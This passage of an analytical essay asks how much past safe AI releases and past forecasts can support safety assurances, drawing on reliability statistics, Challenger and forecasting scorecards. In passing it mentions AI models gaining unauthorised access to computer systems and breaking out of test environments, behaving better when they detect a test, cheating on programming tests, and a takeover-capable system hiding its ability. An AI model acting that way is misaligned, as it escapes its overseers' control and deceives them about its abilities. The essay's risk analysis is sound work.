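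- The planner has to respond well to the danger. Real governments may not, because every country gains from global safety and would rather let others pay for it.

In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk at about 0.1% per year and let it start falling in about 25 years. The chance of surviving forever is then about 65%. They chose some of these values to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

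Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption as the cause of risk when most people who worry about extinction blame technology. In the 2024 model, risk depends directly on technology, which addresses this objection. The model does not address Thorstad's other main objection, that societies may spend far too little on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their results.

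The model also affects how fast society should develop technology. Moving quickly to a safer stage reduces the time people are exposed to danger if the danger comes from having a risky technology, but speed may make no difference if it comes from inventing each new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this second case to Russian roulette, where firing the same shots sooner doesn't change the chance of dying, but stopping lowers it. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

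AI could involve both kinds of danger. A model that people can misuse poses a risk for as long as it is available, and training a much more capable model may be dangerous in itself. Either way, a developer that justifies small risks now by arguing that AI will be safer later needs evidence about the later risks, which an assurance for the next six months does not provide.

### The self-torturer

Taking a 1% risk forty times adds up to a risk of about 33%, so people who would accept the first but never the second have made a mistake somewhere. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) quotes and discusses a case with the same structure, which the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may turn the dial up by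 one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, but at 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off.

Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White objects that this explains the mistake only if the man made a plan. Someone who never planned, and took the money every week until he was in agony, has also made a mistake.

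Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the man's mistake lies in his whole pattern of choices. He wants a life without too much pain, which is a vague goal, and no single turn of the dial ruins it. He can therefore act irrationally overall even though no single choice was irrational. White agrees that the pattern matters, but argues that the man can't learn from this account when to refuse the money.

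White's own rule is that the man may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. White suggests finding such a plan with a method from Erik Carlson. If the man can compare all the settings, he should stop at the highest one that he prefers to every lower setting. If neighbouring settings are too close to compare, he can compare every fiftieth one instead.

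Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that at least one step must change how the man feels. If setting 0 is painless and each setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 must be painless too, which it is not. The change may be only a rise in the chance of slight discomfort from 18% to 19%. His mistake is to treat two similar levels of pain as equal and consider only the money. They recommend comparing settings with a distant one, such as 0, so that the differences are too large to ignore.

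This last reply fits rolling assurances best, because an extra 1% risk matters even when no test can detect it. It also shows why cumulative risk alone is not enough to condemn a series of releases. Benefits add up too, so a person who gives each 1% its full weight and still finds the benefits greater may reasonably accept all forty steps. The mistake is to treat each 1% as zero and so accept a large total risk without weighing it.

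Unlike the pain in Quinn's story, which stays with the man, a risk that people have survived is over. After 39 safe quarters with an independent 1% risk in each, the risk in the next quarter is still 1%, not the 33% that applied to all 40 quarters at the start. Someone deciding about that quarter alone has no reason to count the earlier risks, but someone deciding at the start whether to accept the whole series has to count all of them.

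Under White's rule, as with a risk budget, the chooser evaluates the series of choices from its start. The rule applies only if the chooser could have foreseen the later choices well enough to plan for them, and it lapses if relevant circumstances change in ways nobody could reasonably have predicted. The man with the dial knows every future setting in advance. AI developers can foresee that they will release more models but know much less about what those models will be able to do.

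## Does a run of safe releases show that the next one is safe?

The formula for cumulative risk takes the one-step risk as its input, and a developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe may want to estimate that risk from its record. Statisticians can calculate what the record shows about the risk if each release carried the same unknown chance of catastrophe and no release affected another. Real releases don't meet these conditions, but this simplified case shows the most that anyone could learn from counting them.

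### What 20 safe releases would show

The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, starts from complete ignorance. The risk per release could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Each safe release makes the high values less plausible. After n safe releases and no catastrophes, averaging over the possible values gives:

chance that the next release is catastrophic = 1 / (n + 2)

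After 20 safe releases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is catastrophic at 1/22, or about 4.5%. But the rule assumes a one-half chance of catastrophe before the first release, and hardly anyone believed that about early chatbots. Someone who starts with a lower figure will also end with a lower one, mostly because of that earlier belief rather than the safe releases.

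A zero-failure bound needs no starting belief. If the risk per release is p, the chance of n safe releases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 safe releases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per release is about 14%. If the risk were any higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. A risk of 10% would produce the same record about 12% of the time, so the record can't rule it out.

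| Safe releases so far | Risk of the next one by Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound on the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 14.3% | 45.1% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per release is below 1% takes about 299 safe releases, or 75 years at one per quarter. Showing that it is within the risk budget of 0.025% per quarter would take about 12,000 safe releases.

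Counting individual uses instead of releases gives a smaller upper bound on the risk of each one, but a clean record alone still can't rule out that a catastrophe is likely over another stretch of the same length. Suppose people have used a developer's models a billion times without a catastrophe. The upper bound is then about three in a billion per use. At that level of risk, the next billion uses would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

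### The limit in software engineering

Engineers ran into this limit when they began to use computers to fly aircraft. Aviation rules called for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of testing without failure can show about such a target. For an observer with no prior beliefs, they derived:

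chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing. If the further time t equals t₀, the chance of no failure in that time is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion further hours without failure must first see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testing until a failure occurred would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They assumed a constant chance of failure and noted that a changing one would require even more testing.

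Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove this limit either. Faults that cause frequent errors tend to be found first, so those that remain rarely cause errors and take a long time to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. We would expect even software with many such faults to run for a long time without an error.

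Littlewood and Strigini also applied Laplace's rule to development methods. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They thought this was probably too optimistic, because it treats the new product as a typical member of the same family.

### Confidence in stages

Their conclusion leaves developers with a practical problem, because some systems can be shown to be safe only through use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much further a self-driving vehicle can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. This is a more modest goal than showing that the vehicle is safe for its whole life, and it lets each safe stage of operation justify a larger one.

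Their method needs one piece of prior evidence, the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The rest of the probability, 1 − P, covers systems with some unknown chance q of failing at each use. After n safe uses, the chance that the next m are also safe is at least:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Assessors can avoid guessing q by using whichever value gives the worst result. A very high q would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low q does little harm, so the worst value lies in between. Bishop and colleagues call this approach conservative Bayesian inference.

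Applied to 20 safe releases that were all alike, the formula gives the following requirements:

| Wanted confidence | P needed for the next release to be safe | P needed for the next 20 to be safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 11% | 82% |
| 99% | 59% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.6% |

To be 99.9% sure after twenty safe releases that the twenty-first is safe, a developer must have been about 95% sure before the first one that its models posed no danger at all. The record adds some confidence, but most of it has to come from other sources. For a simple machine in a closed factory, these might be careful design and thorough checking. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car that relies on machine learning is free of faults. Its makers could use tests and simulations to argue that its failure rate is below some small number, but the method then can't show that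 the rate is any lower, however long the car runs safely.

Even a good argument of this kind can be mistaken. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose pre-operation safety assessments proved badly wrong.

Growing use also shortens the period that a safe record can cover. With P at 92%, a safe record supports 95% confidence in five times as much further use as it includes. For a fleet of constant size, one safe year covers the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a safe year covers only about the next year and a half. If use doubled every six months, the record would cover between 15 and 16 months. A longer record would not extend this, because each doubling brings as much new use as all the earlier periods together.

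The method assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bishop and colleagues accept that frequent upgrades to self-driving cars break this assumption. A developer can still count the older version's record if it can show that the upgrade did not make the car less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on such arguments, but that work also starts from evidence that the change was an improvement.

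### When the next release is different

Each new frontier model is usually more capable than the last, more people use it, and they give it more freedom to act. The true risk of the twenty-first release might therefore be far below 4.5% or far above 14%.

Bertrand Russell's chicken illustrates the mistake of relying only on the number of past safe releases. The farmer feeds it every morning, so it expects food every morning, until the day he wrings its neck. To predict that, the chicken would have had to know why the farmer was feeding it, however many mornings it had been fed.

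For AI, the equivalent is to ask why nothing went wrong with earlier models and whether the same reason still applies. If they were too weak to cause a catastrophe, their record is almost irrelevant to a model that is strong enough. If safeguards prevented harm, the record is relevant only from the first model that had the dangerous ability. If 17 of the 20 models lacked that ability, only three releases count. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance that the next release causes a catastrophe, and the upper bound on that chance is 63%.

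A run of safe releases may have occurred because nobody tried to cause harm. The apparent lack of misuse on Anthropic's contractor platforms while the weapons filters were off is some evidence about the people who used those platforms, but not that the filters work. It would be little evidence that a model is safe for the general public to use without filters.

Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so engineers could not say how much one product's record should count toward the next. They saw value in changing a design in small steps, but only if each version stays in use long enough to build a convincing record of its own. AI developers often replace a model within months. Even small changes can do harm. For example, reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that nobody designed to bear it.

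### Challenger

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle when Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a joint in the right booster rocket, where hot gas had destroyed the seals.

Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each of these joints, and their designers did not expect hot gas to touch either one. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. After more damage in 1984, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA accepted the erosion and kept flying.

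In April 1985 gas eroded a ring in another of the booster's joints by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The ring had never sealed, and the gas had begun to erode the backup ring too. NASA's booster manager formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem, then waived the bar for six launches in a row.

Cold made the rubber rings in the shuttle's booster joints slow to spring back into place. Of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, three had heat damage to the rings, while all four colder flights did. The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The 24 safe flights had not tested the joints in such cold, though the damage on them was a clear warning.

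*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report by the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could hardly settle this disagreement, because there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe if the engineers were right, and it was almost certain if the managers were. Solid rockets in general had failed about once in every 25 flights.

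Officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman also objected to this claim. He said it was like a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from having survived the first shot.

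The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened at NASA the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something that departs from what they expected. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warnings were hard to read at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less, which made it look as if engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage seemed too unusual to happen again, and other damage happened so often that it became routine. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the O-rings were not a threat.

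The Commission put much of the blame on managers who failed to pass on warnings. Vaughan argues that staff largely followed the rules, and that budgets, schedules and the structure of the organisation led them to a bad decision. That would explain why replacing managers did not prevent a similar accident. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam struck it during launch, and foam had been coming loose for years.

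### How far the comparison goes

AI developers also work under commercial pressure, and they have sometimes changed a threshold as a model approached it. They also summarise difficult evidence for decision-makers. NASA's top review received a one-page summary of an 18-page analysis of O-ring erosion, and the summary left out temperature. Anthropic's public August report similarly did not show how close the company's research was to doubling its pace. Most importantly, both NASA and AI developers have used past success to justify going into conditions that their record did not cover.

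But NASA had better evidence than AI developers do. It flew much the same design 24 times and recovered nearly all the boosters, so engineers could measure the damage to the rubber seals in thousandths of an inch. AI developers change the model each time, and there is no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, a problem NASA didn't have when it inspected the seals.

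The comparison with Challenger can also make an anomaly seem more dangerous than it is. Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster, but Vaughan points out that parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and most of those problems destroyed nothing. AI models also misbehave in many ways, such as cheating on programming tests, that may never lead to anything worse. NASA's mistake was accepting the O-ring erosion before understanding it, so a developer that accepts an anomaly after finding its cause is not repeating that mistake.

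### Better ways to score an assurance

Suppose an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% per release and a pessimist puts it at 1%. The chance of 20 safe releases is 98% if the optimist is right and 82% if the pessimist is. Someone who thought both equally likely to be right beforehand should now be only about 55% confident in the optimist. The odds would reach 20 to 1 in the optimist's favour after about 330 safe releases.

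Near misses are more informative because they happen more often. Suppose the optimist also expects 2% of models to break out of a test environment, while the pessimist expects 20%. A single breakout is then ten times as likely if the pessimist is right, and a run of 20 models without one is almost 60 times as likely if the optimist is right. Car safety researchers have also turned to near misses because accidents are rare. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how well machine-learning components perform, lists near misses alongside tests and field data as evidence for safety claims.

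Assurances also depend on forecasts and premises that people can check without waiting for a disaster. The shuttle programme and recent AI assurances both provide examples:

| Evidence | Space shuttle | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss | Hot gas got past the first seal and eroded the backup | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests |
| Forecast error | Erosion of 0.171 inches against a predicted maximum of 0.090 | GPT-5.4's task time horizon was longer than either of METR's growth rates implied |
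| Overturned premise | NASA found in 1982 that it could not count on the backup seal in some joints | Anthropic found that its weapons filters had not covered its contractors |

The time horizon was well within METR's stated worst case, and the computer intrusions were far from catastrophic. The filter gap is more serious, because Anthropic had relied on those filters when it called the risk "very low". Anyone who scored that assurance only by whether a catastrophe had happened would have given it a perfect score despite the gap.

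A near miss can also show that a defence worked. It is reassuring if the safeguard worked as intended and has a good chance of doing so again, but alarming if the harm was prevented by luck or by a last line of defence that the developer had not planned to need. In either case, assessors have to know how near misses relate to accidents. Bishop and colleagues describe this relationship as a major concern for self-driving cars.

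Counting near misses also works only if people find them, and Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests missed a serious one. A company that searches harder will report more incidents and may look more dangerous than a careless competitor. A rising count is therefore hard to interpret unless the search stays the same.

### Only survivors can review the record

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Suppose each of 20 releases had carried a 50% risk of human extinction. Humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would see a record of 20 safe releases, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

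Some philosophers argue that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from their own survival, because they could not have observed anything else. Others reply that survival is still much more likely if the risk is low, so it is evidence of low risk even though only survivors can consider it. If the first view is right, even the weak conclusions from Laplace's rule and the zero-failure bound are too optimistic about the risk of extinction.

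The problem is much smaller for disasters that most people would survive. An AI-assisted attack that killed a thousand people would appear in the record, so the absence of one is evidence about attacks of that size. It is also some evidence about larger attacks if smaller ones usually come first. That inference is weakest for an AI takeover, because a system capable of one would have good reason to avoid smaller attempts that might expose it.

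## How have "not within N years" statements fared?

Many safety assurances depend on a claim that AI will not be able to do something for some time. If the claim has a date, people can check it after that date. The record of such claims includes famous failures, long runs of success and many statements too vague to score.

### Famous failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that big inventions often seem decades away even to the people about to make them. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off. They flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

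Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". At the time, physicists could only split atoms by firing particles at them, which was laborious. Rutherford was right that this method would not produce useful power, but nuclear fission can, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in 1938. Yudkowsky sees the same mistake in AI researchers who judge what is possible by how hard their work is today. He estimates that a graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

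The usual example from AI is the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top player without a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Fermi allowed a one-in-ten chance that he was wrong, Rutherford gave no date, and Coulom gave an estimate but said he disliked making predictions. Only Wright named a period without hedging, and he did so in private.

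### How to score denials fairly

Suppose somebody announces every January that an invention will not arrive within two years, and it arrives in the fiftieth year. Only the last two of the 50 announcements are false. People will remember those two, so a collection of famous quotations makes denials look much less accurate than they are. But a 96% success rate is little use to anyone who needed a warning, because both failures came just before the invention arrived.

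A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay shows that even someone who reasons perfectly may get no warning that an event is near. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even when the next roll will be a 1.

A fair score needs a few rules:

- **Count every statement.** The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so nobody can use it to work out how often forecasters are right.
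- **Fix the criterion in advance, and let somebody else judge.** For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, outside volunteers scored the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions in a set order, so they could not just pick the easy ones.
- **Treat unexpired claims as undecided.** A denial can fail early but can't succeed early. If two of ten ten-year denials fail within five years, the failure rate among settled claims is 100%, though the other eight may all turn out true. The fair comparison is between claims whose full periods have ended.
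- **Separate narrow tests from practical use.** A program may pass a language test years before anyone can rely on it at work.
- **Consider how bold the claim was.** Anyone can build up a perfect record by denying things that nobody expects.

### The two-year question

Yudkowsky once attended a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and no technique would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas.

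A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

When Yudkowsky published his essay in 2017, the prediction had a year left, and he cited a paper that had already reported scores of up to 70%. Later histories of the test describe slower progress. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the standard collection to 2018, at 57.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The panellist's two-year prediction therefore held, but it would have failed if it had covered three years.

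Passing the test was also weaker evidence of understanding than its designers had hoped. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them that engineers would find clever tricks for solving the schemas without making any progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the designers, concede that he was right.

The dishwasher claim probably held too, though the panellist did not say whether a single careful demonstration would refute it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that companies building humanoid robots still planned to have people operate them remotely in customers' homes.

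Yudkowsky took the panel's hesitation as a sign that its members had no real model of future progress. He argued that someone who knows what AI won't be able to do in ten years should easily be able to list things it won't be able to do in two. But he had asked for the least impressive thing AI wouldn't be able to do, which forces people to guess exactly where the limit lies. Ruling out an ability is safer the further it is from what AI can already do, so a researcher who doesn't know whether AI will be able to unload a dishwasher in two years may still be justified in ruling out something much harder.

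### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He scores them every year and has promised to continue until 2050. His labels are "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050.

By January 2026, 17 of the "no earlier than" dates had passed, and Brooks reported no errors among them in either of his reviews that year. For example, he had correctly predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying packages from a van into a house before 2025. By the zero-failure calculation used for safe releases, a perfect score on 17 independent predictions would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%. Brooks's record is weaker evidence than that, because six of his predictions concern driverless vehicles and so are not independent.

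Brooks did worse at predicting when things would arrive. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory and no obvious repeated patterns to be in use in 2025, but judges that this has not happened. Looking back over the first eight years, he says his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

In his latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), published on July 26, Brooks scored seven more predictions:

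| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What Brooks reported in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027 | No city had considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
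| A robot helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robots deliver packages from the vehicle into the house | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | No earlier than 2027 | The next flight to the space station was due in 2027 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Missed, because both companies had paused their flights |

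Brooks counted the six denials as correct before any of their dates had arrived. The electric-car prediction is safe, because sales would have to more than triple within months to prove it wrong. His case against the robots relies on the lack of visible progress, which is weaker evidence, so it would be better to wait for the date before counting that denial as correct.

The most doubtful score is for Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would not pick people up and drop them off wherever they like within part of a city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he doesn't accept that his prediction failed, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. This help is important, as a power cut in December 2025 showed. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog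 built up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

However, Brooks agreed to count Waymo-style services when he scored his prediction about 50 cities. If he applied the same standard to the 2032 prediction, it would have been wrong by about eight years. He also generously counts large language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning that he predicted for between 2023 and 2027, though they are a form of deep learning.

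Boldness matters because a denial can be correct even if its date is decades too early. Brooks, for example, gave 2032 as the earliest date for people to use cargo already landed on Mars, and 2036 for the first permanent colony there. He now calls both dates wildly optimistic, but expects to mark the predictions as "not wrong".

### Gary Marcus's predictions and bets

In *Review of past predictions*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. He was highly confident that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year, and he was right. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

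In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, without identifying the one that failed. Some were clear, checkable denials, such as that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Others were almost certain to come true, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue. A third group gave no standard for failure. For example, Marcus predicted that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) would "continue to haunt" generative AI, but didn't say how rare they would have to become to prove him wrong. His score therefore doesn't measure how well he can foresee surprising events. He was worse at predicting what investors would do, and admits he had doubted OpenAI would get another big funding round before it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

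Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has clearer terms. They listed ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At these odds, the bet is worth taking for Marcus if he thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of failing. Accepting it therefore does not commit him to a confident prediction that AI will fail, though he has made one elsewhere.

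The bet is still undecided, and so is Marcus's prediction that general AI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. It is also too early to check the claim in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) that there is essentially no chance of general AI within seven years. These claims may be well argued, but they do not yet count as successful denials.

### Predictions that AI would arrive early

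Confident predictions that AI capabilities would arrive soon have a poor record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Simon also predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but no machine was close to that by 1985.

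Brooks tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that he collected from major executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then. Musk's AI forecast for 2025 also failed. On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would be superhuman at every digital task by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that this is much the same forecast with a later date. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no response.

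AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 12 forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by August. The only correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a narrow test. The four incorrect ones included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes an agent that spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a menu on a property website.

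A forecast can miss its date and still be close. Another of the four failures was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products.

These failures also do not provide separate evidence that denials are reliable. General AI did not arrive in 2025, and that one fact made Musk's forecast wrong and Marcus's denial right.

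### What a larger sample showed

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, rather than picking out memorable cases. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

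The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. Five people, including Brooks, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown:

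| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and people who work on general AI expect it soonest. They may know more, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to choose that work. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

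This sample consists of predicted arrival dates, so we can't use it to calculate how often denials were right. It suggests that a confident date from an expert is weak evidence by itself. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong describes a later paper he wrote with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which examined five famous cases and found that experts were generally overconfident.

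### First successes and widespread use

Denials that a technology would soon be in widespread use have mostly held. Denials that anyone would soon make it work at all, or pass a narrow test, have a more mixed record:

| What the forecaster doubted | Held | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first success or a high test score | The panellist on Winograd schemas | Wright on flight, Fermi on chain reactions, Coulom on Go |
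| Practical or widespread use | Brooks on driverless taxis in ten cities before 2025, Marcus on AI replacing 10% of workers in 2025 | Brooks on driverless taxis in one city, if remote help is allowed |

A bet on AI progress fits the same pattern. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market, at one point gave them an 8% chance of winning. This price shows that traders expected them to lose, but it is not the bet's final result.

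A plausible reason for the difference is that one team with a good idea can produce a first success, which outsiders may not see coming, while widespread use also requires factories, permits, customers and reliability in unusual conditions. Brooks thinks deploying a technology widely enough to reshape the world economy takes decades.

The evidence is still thin: a few dozen statements, many of them overlapping, with Brooks and Marcus judging most of their own. The famous failures are also a biased sample, because they became famous by failing. At least one forecaster also erred in the opposite direction, reporting on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their numerical forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress on benchmarks, though they had greatly underestimated AI revenue.

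If the pattern is real, the good record of denials about deployment is only limited reassurance about catastrophic risk. For AI to speed up AI research dangerously, one company would have to make it work on its own computers. The company wouldn't have to wait for customers or city permits, so this is closer to a first success than to widespread use. Rogue replication would require much more practical reliability, so difficulties like those that have slowed robots and driverless cars may delay it too, but only one group of AI agents would have to overcome them.

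## How accurate have numerical forecasts of AI been one to three years ahead?

Brooks and Marcus mostly made yes-or-no predictions and judged the results themselves. The organisers of a forecasting contest put the same questions to many people, ask for numerical answers and fix the scoring rules in advance. The results show how far off forecasters usually are and in which direction, which helps a reader decide how much to adjust an assurance that depends on a forecast.

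### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible values for each score.

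| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

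The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and in 2021 forecasters expected it to first pass 50% in 2025, reaching 52%. By 2025, models were scoring above 97% on a subset of the MATH problems. Forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberate interference.

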